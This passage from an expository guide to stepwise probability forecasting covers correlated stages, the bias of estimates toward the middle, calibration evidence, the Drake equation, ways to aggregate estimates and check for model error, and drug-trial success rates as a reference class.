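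A forecaster can describe a few possible worlds in advance and calculate how the earlier stages should change the later estimates, instead of trying to imagine a run of surprises and learn from it. The first step is to name the common causes, facts that would help or hurt several stages at once. For the cattle vaccine, the most important might be how much the agriculture ministry wants one. The forecaster then writes down two or three versions of the world that differ in this respect, gives each a weight, and estimates the probability of every stage within each version.

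| Version of the world | Weight | Candidate found | Trials passed | Sale permitted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry is committed to a vaccine | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.729 |
| The ministry is lukewarm | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.216 |
| The ministry is hostile | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.027 |

The last step is to average the products, using the weights:

0.25 × 0.729 + 0.50 × 0.216 + 0.25 × 0.027 = 0.30

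Averaging each stage first and then multiplying gives 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.22, which ignores the dependence between the stages. Multiplying first and then averaging the products accounts for it. If the first two stages succeed, the weight on a committed ministry rises from 0.25 to 0.50, which raises the chance of permission from 0.60 to 0.73. The forecaster can calculate this change instead of guessing it.

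The estimates within each version still have to allow for any remaining dependence between stages, such as an earlier stage leaving less time for later ones. If timing matters a lot, the forecaster can treat early and late discovery as separate versions. At least one version should represent the view of someone who disagrees with the forecaster, preferably using that person's own stage estimates. Otherwise the model contains no rival view that early successes could support.

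Some indirect evidence supports considering the versions side by side. In Aina and colleagues' experiment, people who made estimates for both colours on the same screen were about as accurate as people who had seen the ball when the two colours were equally informative. The comparison did not help when one colour was more informative than the other.

The result also depends on how far apart the versions are. If two versions are equally likely, and every stage has a probability of 0.95 in one and 0.25 in the other, the average per stage is again 0.60, but the total is 0.44. The forecaster can choose between this pair and the three versions in the table by working out what each set implies about a stage that has a track record. The pair implies a 0.90 chance of permission for a vaccine that has passed its trials, and the three versions imply 0.73. The regulator's past decisions on such vaccines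 may show which figure is closer.

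## Cautious stage estimates and the number of stages

A forecaster who conditions every stage correctly can still give estimates that are too moderate, such as 0.86 when the probability should be 0.95. An error of that size hardly matters for one stage, but over ten stages it turns a 60% chance into 22%. Yudkowsky was referring to this mistake when he complained about middling probabilities.

### Why estimates drift toward the middle

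One cause is random error. An estimate that should be 0.97 can easily be 0.20 too low, but it can't be more than 0.03 too high. Errors that would cancel out at 0.50 therefore lower the average estimate near 1 and raise it near 0.

Fear of seeming overconfident probably adds to this. Someone who turns out to be wrong looks more foolish after saying 99% than after saying 85%. Feedback on single forecasts does little to discourage such caution. If a stage has a true probability of 0.95, a forecaster who says 0.86 worsens their expected Brier score by only (0.95 − 0.86)², or 0.008. If the forecaster multiplies ten such estimates and gives 22% to an outcome that deserves 60%, the expected score worsens by 0.14.

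Even odds can also act as an anchor. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people learned that a group was 70% engineers and 30% lawyers, or the reverse. When they knew nothing else about a member, they correctly gave a 0.70 or 0.30 chance that he was an engineer. They then read a description of "Dick" as a capable, married man, which had no bearing on his profession, and said 0.50 whichever group he came from. Similarly, a forecaster who knows that a regulator approves 90% of similar vaccines might drift toward 0.50 after reading an uninformative profile of the regulator's new director.

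### The random-error model

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, worked out what random error would do on its own. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting how often the event happened, but they misread each case with probability d. Suppose someone recalls 100 product trials, of which 95 succeeded, and d is 0.1. On average they misread 9.5 of the successes as failures and only half of one failure as a success, so they count 86 successes. For a true probability p:

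average estimate = p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × d = (1 − 2d)p + d

The error is zero at p = 0.50 and largest at the ends of the scale. Averaging many estimates doesn't remove it, because most of the misreadings are in the same direction.

The formula also predicts subadditivity. If exactly one of n events must happen, their true probabilities add up to 1, and the average estimates add up to

(1 − 2d) × 1 + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d

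With two possibilities the total is exactly 1, and with five possibilities and d = 0.1 it is 1.30. Support theory attributes the excess to how people group unnamed alternatives together, whereas here each extra listed possibility adds another d to the total.

Costello and Watts tested the model by asking 66 students about the weather on a random day in Ireland. A person's estimates for "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" should add up to their estimate for "cold", but the model predicts that the sum will be too high by d. The average excess was between 23 and 27 percentage points in the four comparisons where the model predicts d, and 49 and 53 points in the two where it predicts 2d. All six results fit an error rate, d, of about 0.25.

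The model also predicts that the errors should cancel in certain combinations of estimates. One is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which equals zero in probability theory. In an earlier experiment with 83 people, this expression averaged 0.7 of a percentage point, even though the same people rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in 49% of cases.

The other results fit the model less well. Among the 66 students, that combination averaged −3.9 points and another, also predicted to be zero, averaged +3.8, so only the average of the two was close to the prediction. The model also can't explain why the intelligence analysts mentioned earlier gave two exhaustive categories a total probability of only 91%. Random error of this kind is probably one of several sources of moderate estimates.

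Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, found more subadditivity when people divided their attention while judging. The researchers attribute this to a limit on how many alternatives people can compare at once, though extra random error would have the same effect. Under either explanation, it is a bad idea to estimate thirty stages in one sitting while distracted.

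### Hedging and conditional probabilities

A rival model treats the same pull toward the middle as sensible. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, point out that someone who has seen a single throw hit its target shouldn't conclude that every throw will. In their model, people recall or imagine N cases and then hedge by adding β successes and β failures:

estimate = (successes + β) / (N + 2β)

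With β = 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession. The average estimate equals Costello and Watts's when d = β/(N + 2β), so hedging with β = 1 after eight cases gives the same average as an error rate of 0.1. With two categories and k = 2d, the formula for equal shares among listed categories also gives this average. It is therefore impossible to tell from average estimates whether the cause is random error, hedging or an anchor at even odds.

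The two models differ on conditional probabilities, which a stepwise model needs. Zhu and colleagues assume that people estimate these like any other probability, so a stage that should get 0.95 gets 0.86 on average. In a later extension of Costello and Watts's model, people can misread both the stage and the condition. Suppose the earlier stages have a joint probability of 0.20, the next stage should get 0.95, and d is 0.1. People then read 26% of cases as having passed the earlier stages and 16.3% as having passed the next one too. Their estimate for the next stage is therefore 0.163/0.26, or 0.63. In this model, the underestimate would be largest for late stages of an unlikely chain.

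Zhu and colleagues tested their own model in two experiments on English weather. It gave the best fit to average estimates for 68% of participants in one experiment and 62% in the other. The results were mixed when they compared the full spread of each person's answers. On this evidence 0.86 is the safer figure, but neither experiment involved a chain of stages.

### Three cases with the same error rate

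With d = 0.1, the average estimate is 0.8p + 0.1. The last column of the table applies that formula to the probability of the whole outcome, as if the forecaster had not divided it into stages.

| Case | True probability of each event | Average estimate of each | True total | Total calculated from the estimates | Average direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stages, all necessary | 0.95 | 0.86 | 60% | 22% | 58% |
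| Ten independent hazards, any one sufficient | 0.01 | 0.108 | 9.6% | 68% | 18% |
| Two stages, both necessary | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1% | 3.2% | 11% |

The error lowers the overall estimate when the stages are likely, and raises it when they are unlikely or when the forecaster is adding up a list of hazards. Avoiding ten hazards of 1% each is equivalent to getting through ten stages at 99% each. In both cases, the error lowers the estimated probability that everything goes right, whether that means completing every stage or avoiding every hazard.

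Dividing the question still helps when there are two unlikely stages. The multiplied estimate is about three times too high, compared with about eleven times for the direct estimate.

An error rate of 0.1 is low compared with the 0.25 that fits the Irish students' answers. At 0.25, a stage whose probability should be 0.95 is estimated at 0.725, and ten such stages multiply to 4%. But the students were answering dozens of quick questions about the weather, and a forecaster who researches each stage should do better.

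### Overconfidence in real forecasts

Records of real forecasts mostly show the opposite problem, overconfidence. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 members of the Good Judgment Project. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. The gap was wider at high confidence levels. Forecasts made with 95% confidence were right 90% of the time, and those made with complete certainty were right 84% of the time. An hour of training combined with teamwork cut average overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 0.7.

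Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, a paper from the project's commercial successor, compared its most accurate forecasters, the superforecasters, with people on a site that anyone can join. When people on the open site gave probabilities near zero, averaging 0.4%, the events happened 6.5% of the time. Across the whole scale, their forecasts differed from the actual frequencies by 6.8 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for the superforecasters. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), superforecasters are less likely than others to call something certain or to say 50–50 when unsure.

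Staff at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy showed signs of both reluctance to give very high probabilities and overconfidence. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reports that staff gave more than 90% confidence to only 8 of their 743 scored predictions. Only slightly more than half of those 8 came true, though eight cases are too few to measure the error well. Events they gave a chance of 10% or less happened 12% of the time, compared with an average forecast of 6%.

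If these error rates carried over to stepwise models, multiplied estimates would often be too high. Ten stages estimated at 95% each multiply to 60%, but if each really happens 90% of the time, the right answer is 35%. Ten independent hazards estimated at 0.4% each give a 4% chance of at least one, but if the true rate is 6.5% each, the chance is 49%. A forecaster who responds to Yudkowsky's criticism by raising every 90% to 99% could therefore make the final estimate less accurate.

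An estimate near 50% isn't necessarily cautious. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), an AI model estimated its chances of solving 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine. It solved two of the 42 problems to which it had given a chance between 50% and 59%.

The same random error can make estimates too cautious on average and overconfident at the extremes, because researchers measure the two differently. They measure caution by averaging the estimates for events with a known probability, and overconfidence by counting how often events given the same forecast, such as 95%, happened. Suppose 100 stages each have a true probability of 0.90, and a forecaster gives half of them 0.75 and half 0.95. The average estimate is 0.85, which is too low, yet the stages given 0.95 happen only 90% of the time. *The Autocorrelated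 Bayesian Sampler* describes a single sampling process that also produces cautious probabilities and overconfident ranges for quantities.

This does not fully reconcile the evidence, because the stages given 0.75 in the invented example happen 90% of the time, and the real records show no such underestimation. Karvetski found that people on the open site generally overestimated the probability of events they rated above 50%, and Open Philanthropy's predictions of 70% to 80% came true slightly less than 70% of the time.

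The choice of questions may explain the difference. The tournament's sponsor avoided events that it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance, so an estimate of 99% was rarely justified. A list of stages, however, often includes near-certainties, such as the laboratory still being open next year, and excessive caution would do the most damage on these. The tournament record is a better guide to contested stages, such as whether a government will permit a controversial product, and it suggests that very high estimates for them are usually too high.

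### Stages chosen to suit a conclusion

When estimates are cautious, the extra stages that Yudkowsky expected motivated sceptics to add can lower the total even if they aren't real obstacles. A sceptic about the cattle vaccine could divide the government's permission into five pieces of paperwork, such as logging the application and assigning a reviewer. Even if all five are certain to happen, with d = 0.1 each gets an estimate of 0.90 on average, and together they multiply the total by 0.59.

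An alarmist can do the reverse with hazards. If five side effects are in fact impossible but each gets a 10% chance on average, the estimated chance that at least one occurs is 41%. None of the separate figures looks extreme, so a reader who checks them one at a time may not object.

An enthusiast may prefer a short list of stages. Three doubtful stages, each with a probability of 0.50, have a true joint probability of 0.125. An enthusiast who merges them into one stage called "commercialisation" would give it 0.20 on average under the same model, and perhaps much more if the vague label hides the difficulties. A forecaster can limit all three tricks by asking what evidence suggests that each stage might fail, or that each hazard might occur, and by grouping the trivial ones into a single catch-all. Someone who disagrees with the forecaster should also check whether any broad label hides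 serious stages.

### Merging stages and estimating again

Forecasters can test whether the number of stages affects their answer by merging adjacent stages into broader ones, estimating those without looking at the earlier numbers, and recalculating the total. If the estimates were accurate, the total would stay the same, but with d = 0.1 it changes a lot.

| Events left after merging | Ten stages at 0.95 (true total 60%) | Ten hazards at 0.01 (true total 9.6%) |
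|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 68% |
| 5 | 38% | 46% |
| 2 | 52% | 26% |
| 1 | 58% | 18% |

A large change shows that at least one set of estimates is wrong, but not which. The total can rise because the separate estimates were too cautious or didn't fully allow for earlier successes. It can also rise because the forecaster overestimated the probability of the merged stage, as Fischhoff's volunteers did with their spinners. To reduce that risk, the forecaster can describe the merged stage as a single event ("the vaccine gets from the laboratory to a permit") and ask someone who hasn't seen the separate stages to estimate it.

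Merging helps most when the stages are likely. When the two stages each have a probability of 0.10, merging them raises the average estimate from 3.2% to 11%, further from the true 1%. Unlikely stages are therefore better kept separate, as are stages that have their own track records.

A forecaster can estimate the size of the pull from a list of exclusive outcomes. If someone separately judges the four ways the vaccine project could end, and the estimates add up to 1.20, the formula for the total, 1 + (n − 2)d, gives d = 0.1. This figure is rough because other effects also inflate such totals, and Costello and Watts used dozens of comparisons to estimate each student's error rate. The forecaster also can't correct each stage's estimate just by reversing the formula for the pull. That would turn 0.86 into 0.95, but 0.95 into an impossible 1.06, because the formula describes averages and a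 single estimate may have erred upward.

Mellers, Baker and colleagues, in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, describe consistency as a "silver standard" for judging estimates when the truth is not available. A forecaster can be consistently wrong, so a total that barely changes when stages are merged may still be inaccurate. If merging moves the total from 22% to 52%, the forecaster should look for outside evidence on the merged stages, such as the share of past vaccine candidates that eventually got a permit, before reporting either figure.

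## Combining the stages and checking the total

Forecasters usually give one number for each stage and report the product, which hides how unsure they were about each number. A forecaster can show that uncertainty in the total by giving each stage a range and multiplying the ranges.

### Multiplying ranges

Suppose each of the cattle vaccine's three stages has a probability of 0.30, 0.60 or 0.90, and the forecaster thinks all three values are equally likely. The 27 combinations give products from 0.027 to 0.729. The mean is 0.216, the same as 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60, but the median is only 0.162. The products are skewed because most combinations include at least one low number, and the few that don't are generally much larger.

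Realistic ranges have too many combinations to list, so a computer samples them using Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value from each stage's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

The forecaster should report both the mean and the median because they have different uses. The mean is the probability to use for a bet. If a coin toss decides whether a project has a 0.02 or a 0.50 chance of success, projects like it will succeed 26% of the time, which is the mean of the two. The true chance is as likely to be below the median as above it, so the median shows what the forecaster can expect to believe after learning more.

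If the uncertainties about the stages are independent, the mean of the simulation equals the product of the stage means, so using ranges shows the spread but doesn't change the probability of a single outcome. The probability does change when a hidden factor, such as the ministry's commitment to the cattle vaccine, raises or lowers the probabilities of several stages together. Ranges also matter when many attempts share the same uncertain probabilities, as in estimates of how common alien civilisations are.

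### The Drake equation

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Published answers range from 0.0003 to 100 million. The larger ones raise the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen another civilisation if they are so common. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the puzzle comes from using a single figure for each factor.

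They begin with an invented case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around any one star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 expected civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from that range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

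The mean number of civilisations in the simulation is still 100, but half of the draws give an expected number below about 9, and about 2% give more than 1,000. One in a billion was the right probability for a single star, but it was a mistake to treat 100 billion stars as independent trials with exactly that probability, because the same unknown factors apply to all of them.

For the real equation, the researchers chose these ranges:

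| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per system with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Share of habitable planets where life begins | Almost 0 to 1 |
| fi | Share of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Share of intelligent civilisations that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
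| L | Years a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Six of the factors are log-uniform, meaning that a value between 0.01 and 0.1, for example, is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. The share of planets where life begins is 1 − e⁻ʳ, where r is the expected number of times life starts on a planet. The median of r is 1, but its standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, so in about 42% of draws r is below one in 10 billion.

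The mean of N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. N is below 1 in 52% of draws, which is roughly the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Anyone who saw only the mean would expect a crowded galaxy. When the researchers instead drew each factor from published estimates, the mean was 53 million, the median was 100, and the chance that N is below 1 was 30%.

The result depends heavily on the range for the origin of life. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, N is below 1 in 41% of draws. But if life begins on between 1% and 100% of habitable planets, again log-uniform, the share of draws with N below 1 falls from 52% to about 20%. The chance of being alone in the observable universe, which Sandberg and colleagues put at 38%, falls to zero because N can no longer come close to the required 10⁻¹⁰.

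The researchers defend their enormous range partly by arguing that the rate at which life starts may depend exponentially on the size of the molecules it needs. Simulation can't test that judgment. When a forecaster widens the range for a stage, most of the added range is at the low end, because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Combining several people's estimates

When several people estimate the same stages, the total can depend on whether they combine their estimates before or after multiplying the stage probabilities. Here are two invented groups of three people, with each person estimating two stages.

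| | Group 1: (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) | Group 2: (0.9, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5), (0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's product | 0.09, 0.09, 0.25 | 0.81, 0.25, 0.01 |
| Product of the medians | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Median of the products | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Product of the means | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the products | 0.14 | 0.36 |

In the first group, two people each see a serious obstacle, but at different stages. Taking the median at each stage discards both warnings and gives 0.25, although two of the three people think the outcome has only a 0.09 chance. In the second group, one person is optimistic at every stage and another is pessimistic at every stage. Averaging each stage before multiplying ignores this consistency and gives 0.25, whereas the mean of the three totals is 0.36. The choice of method matters in practice, as superforecasters found when their stage-by-stage estimates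 of AI risk gave conflicting totals.

If people disagree because they have different overall views of the world, each person should multiply their own stage estimates before the group averages the totals. If they know about different stages, it is better to build one chain from the best-informed estimate for each stage. For example, if the first two people in the first group are each an expert on the stage they rated at 0.1, the best total may be close to 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and none of the averages in the table is near that.

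The forecaster must also choose between the mean and the median. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that random error pulls the mean of people's forecasts toward 0.5, but not the median. The median is therefore often safer for a single stage that everyone considers very likely. The mean is right for totals that represent distinct possibilities, such as three equally plausible theories of how a regulator behaves, because the outcome's probability is then the average of its probabilities under the three theories.

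### Allowing for a faulty model

All of these calculations assume that the model itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption:

P(X) = P(X given model sound) × P(sound) + P(X given model unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. Then:

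P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The answer is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Adding stages that reduced the report's estimate to one in a trillion would therefore barely change the reader's answer.

The chance of a serious flaw in the report may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never meet the standard for retraction. Longer arguments also have more places for a mistake. One analysis of whether a particle collider in New York could destroy the Earth used about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

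The mistake may be in the model rather than the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

The probability of the outcome if the model is unsound is harder to estimate. A reasonable starting point is the probability the forecaster would have given without the model. This reasoning is behind the rule in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* that an argument someone trusts at 99% can lower their probability by at most a factor of 100, however small the number it produces.

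An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Physicists had argued that the collider was safe partly because natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

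Doubt about a model raises an estimate that is almost zero, because nearly any alternative is higher, and likewise lowers an estimate that is almost 1. It could lower a middling estimate as easily as raise it.

The allowance can matter for less extreme estimates too. Kaufman's cryonics model gave a 1 in 567 chance of revival. If there is a 10% chance that the model is unsound, and a 5% chance of revival if it is, the total rises to about 1 in 150. That is still below the 1 in 33 chance Kaufman would need to sign up. Reaching that threshold would require the chance of revival if the model is unsound to be almost 30%. The allowance should leave out any missing routes that the catch-all already covers, or the forecaster will count them twice.

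### Four checks, in order

The forecaster should write down a direct estimate of the outcome before multiplying the stage probabilities, because the product will act as an anchor once it is known. A colleague who hasn't seen the stages can give a more independent estimate. Suppose the colleague gives the cattle vaccine a 0.60 chance of being on sale by the deadline. The stepwise model, including importing and the catch-all, gives 0.42.

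Next, someone should build a stepwise model of the opposite outcome. No vaccine will be on sale only if the laboratory's route fails, nobody imports one legally, and no unlisted route works. A second colleague estimates these conditional probabilities as 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80, which multiply to 0.39. The two totals add up to 0.81 instead of 1, so at least one of them is too low. Cautious estimates produce this kind of shortfall because both models multiply them. The check works only if the second model uses fresh estimates. If the forecaster gets each number by subtracting an earlier one from 1, the totals will always add up to 1.

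The third check is a reference class. Suppose that of 30 past vaccine programmes for similar livestock diseases, 16 (53%) had a vaccine legally on sale within the same number of years. The list has to include every programme that started, because abandoned ones are easy to miss and leaving them out inflates the success rate. A narrower class, such as programmes against the same family of viruses, is also worth trying. If the two classes give very different rates, the choice of class is a major source of uncertainty.

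The last check is to replace the model's figures with figures from the record, one at a time, to see which stage accounts for the gap.

| Part of the model | Model's estimate | Past programmes | Total if only this figure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate found | 0.60 | 25 of 30 (0.83) | 0.48 |
| Trials passed | 0.60 | 19 of 25 (0.76) | 0.46 |
| Sale permitted | 0.60 | 14 of 19 (0.74) | 0.45 |
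| Another route works after the laboratory's fails | 0.26 | 2 of 16 (0.13) | 0.31 |

The first stage matters most, but all three stage estimates are below the record. The model also gives other routes about twice the probability that the record supports, which partly offsets the low stage estimates in the total. Comparing only the totals, 0.42 and 0.53, would not have shown these opposing errors.

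Without such a record, the forecaster can set each estimate in turn to the top and bottom of its range and see which stage moves the total most. Usually the estimate for the least certain stage should also change most when new evidence contradicts the total. When Sandberg and colleagues took into account that nobody has detected aliens, their median estimate of the share of planets where life begins fell by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, depending on the type of observation, while their median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime fell by a factor of about two at most.

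### When the figures disagree

The forecaster should first look for a mistake, such as two people using different deadlines, and then for a reason to trust one figure over another. If the cattle disease mutates unusually fast, 0.60 may be a better estimate of the chance of finding a candidate than the record's 0.83. If the disease is not unusual, the forecaster should move the estimate most of the way to the record's figure.

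If an unexplained gap remains, averaging the two estimates is a sensible default. The squared error of the average is never larger than the average of their squared errors, and it is much smaller when the estimates err in opposite directions. Suppose the vaccine's true chance is 0.50. The direct estimate of 0.60 is too high by 0.10 and the multiplied estimate of 0.42 is too low by 0.08, but their average is off by only 0.01. If the true chance is 0.70, both estimates are too low, and the average is worse than the direct estimate.

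The more reliable estimate deserves more weight. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* shows how to calculate the random error in a stepwise estimate from the errors in its parts. If the typical error is 20% for a direct estimate and 35% for the product of the stages, the direct estimate should get about three times as much weight.

The choice of average matters more when probabilities are very small. The ordinary average of 0.0001 and 0.10 is about 0.05, while averaging the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p), gives about 0.003. The higher figure is right if one of the two estimates is correct and the forecaster has no idea which, because this is the faulty-model formula with a 50% chance that the model is unsound. The lower figure makes more sense if both estimates are noisy readings of the same evidence. If the choice of average would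 change the decision, more research on the stage that makes the estimates differ will help more than a better formula.

Psychologists have studied a more general way to reconcile estimates, by replacing them with the closest set that obeys the rules of probability. "Closest" usually means the smallest sum of squared changes. For the two vaccine models, this adds about 0.10 to each total, giving 0.51 for success and 0.49 for failure. This is the same as averaging 0.42 with the 0.61 that the opposite model implies.

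When the rules involve only addition, this adjustment improves the combined Brier score of any set of forecasts that breaks them, whatever the outcome. It can still make an individual forecast worse. If the vaccine never goes on sale, 0.51 was a worse forecast of success than 0.42, but the improvement in the forecast of failure outweighs this. Using squared changes also works badly for tiny probabilities. If the two models give 0.001 and 0.97, the adjustment raises the smaller figure about fifteenfold. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) discusses another distance measure, KL-divergence, which is more sensitive to proportional changes in small probabilities.

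The guarantee doesn't cover rules that involve multiplication, so the evidence for those cases has to come from experiments. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed two datasets. In one, 58 students judged related statements about general knowledge. In the other, 2,858 people estimated ordinary and conditional probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle. The researchers first made each person's answers consistent, then gave more weight to people whose original answers had needed less correction. Compared with weighting everyone equally, this reduced the average error by up to 21% for general knowledge and up to 38% for the turtles.

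The turtle result is less relevant to forecasting than it looks. Anyone who applied the rules of probability correctly to the statistics would get the right answer, whereas a forecaster can apply the rules correctly and still be wrong. Early studies, including the one by Wright and colleagues, found no reliable link between consistency and accuracy, though Collins and colleagues argue that those studies were too small to detect one.

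The reanalysis also shows a weakness in the opposite-outcome check. Someone who knows nothing can pass it by answering 0.50 to both questions, because the answers add up to 1. Four people in the turtle experiments gave 0.50 for everything, and the method counted them as perfectly consistent. In the general-knowledge task, weighting by consistency worked better when related questions were far apart, probably because people who knew the answer stayed consistent while guessers forgot what they had said. A forecaster working alone can therefore make the check more informative by building the second model some days after the first, without looking at the earlier numbers.

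## Estimating whether a technology will succeed

The checks on the cattle-vaccine model used an invented record of 30 past programmes. Drug companies have a real record of this kind, because almost every new medicine goes through the same trials in the same order, and data firms count how many pass each one. Most other technologies have no such record, so forecasters have to rely on experts or their own judgment.

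### Counting drugs through their trials

A company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I is mainly a safety test, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients. The company then applies to a regulator for approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the success rates for 2014 to 2023, from the database of its subsidiary Citeline.

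| Stage | Share that pass | Drugs left from 1,000 that enter Phase I |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55% | 72 |
| Regulatory approval | 92% | 67 |

Multiplying the four rates gives 0.067, so about 1 in 15 drugs that enter Phase I reaches the market.

Each of these rates is a conditional probability. The 28% for Phase II is calculated only from drugs that reached Phase II, which normally requires passing Phase I. The rate therefore already reflects whatever passing Phase I implies about a drug's later chances, and the forecaster doesn't have to imagine it.

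In a hypothetical group of 100 drugs entering a first trial, 50 act on the right biological target and have a 0.80 probability of passing any trial. The other 50 act on the wrong target and have a 0.20 probability. On average, 40 right-target drugs and 10 wrong-target drugs pass the first trial, and 32 and 2 of these pass the second. A data firm that can't tell the two kinds apart will record pass rates of 50% and 68%. Multiplying these rates gives 34%, the correct share of the group that passes both trials, whereas a forecaster who assumed 50% for each trial would get 25%. The second rate is higher because four fifths of the drugs in the second trial act on the right target, compared with half in the first. A forecaster who raises the 68% further because a drug passed the first trial counts the same evidence twice.

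In real records, the four rates don't come from following one set of drugs. A drug that finished Phase III in 2014 had probably entered Phase I years before the period began. That matters when the rates are changing, and Norstella reports that Phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the latest three years. The estimated chance of approval has fallen too, from 10.4% in a widely cited 2014 benchmark that Chancellor (2024) mentions in a review of the Citeline data.

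Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, argue that multiplying phase rates gives a biased estimate. They instead compared the number of drugs that 18 large companies took into Phase I between 2006 and 2022 with the number that won US approval. The success rate averaged 14.3% and ranged from 8% to 23% across companies. This average is about twice the Citeline figure, but the companies and years also differ, so the method may account for only part of the gap.

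### Applying an average to one drug

The average probability for a group can be accurate even if it doesn't match the probability for any member. In the invented example, drugs have a 34% chance of passing both trials on average, but the chance is 64% for a drug with the right target and 4% for a drug with the wrong one.

Real drugs also differ a great deal in their chances of success. According to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*, biologics (drugs made using living cells) had a 9.1% chance of getting from Phase I to US approval, compared with 5.7% for conventional small molecules. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* reports that 9.6% of all drugs but only 6.2% of psychiatric drugs succeeded from 2006 to 2015. Phase II had the lowest pass rate for both, at 30.7% overall and 24% in psychiatry.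 A forecaster who used the psychiatric rate for Phase II but the overall averages for the other stages would give a psychiatric drug a 7.5% chance, which is still too high.

Narrower classes give noisier estimates, however. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) used 406,038 entries of trial data on more than 21,000 compounds and estimated a 3.4% success rate for cancer drugs, when earlier studies had found 5.1%. Their single-year estimate fell to 1.7% in 2012 and rose to 8.3% in 2015. A company deciding whether to fund one cancer drug could get very different estimates depending on which years it looked up.

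The record also counts drugs dropped for commercial reasons as failures. Norstella points out that companies abandon many drugs because a rival is ahead and the drug is unlikely to earn back its cost. An investor wants to count those cases, but someone asking only whether a drug would help patients should leave them out, which raises the success rate.

Replacing one stage's rate with a better estimate can make the rates for later stages wrong. The health-data company IQVIA (2026) reports that AI-enabled programmes at emerging drug companies had a 75% success rate in Phase I over the latest three years. Using 75% instead of 47% raises the chance of approval from 6.7% to 10.6%. But the other three rates come from drugs that passed Phase I at the old rate. If AI mainly helps companies design safer molecules, the extra drugs that pass may be safe but ineffective. In the worst case, they all fail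 in Phase II, its pass rate drops from 28% to 18%, and the chance of approval stays at 6.7%.

None of these rates includes a deadline. IQVIA found that industry-wide success rates were holding steady, while development times had lengthened to match the longest of the past decade. So a drug's chance of approval by a given year can fall even if its chance of ever being approved does not.

### Technical hurdles without a record

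A new kind of solar cell has no record like this, so research managers can use expert elicitation, in which an analyst interviews specialists to get their probabilities. Erin Baker and colleagues have done this for solar power and carbon capture, dividing success into technical hurdles. The US National Research Council has developed a related method for judging Department of Energy programmes.

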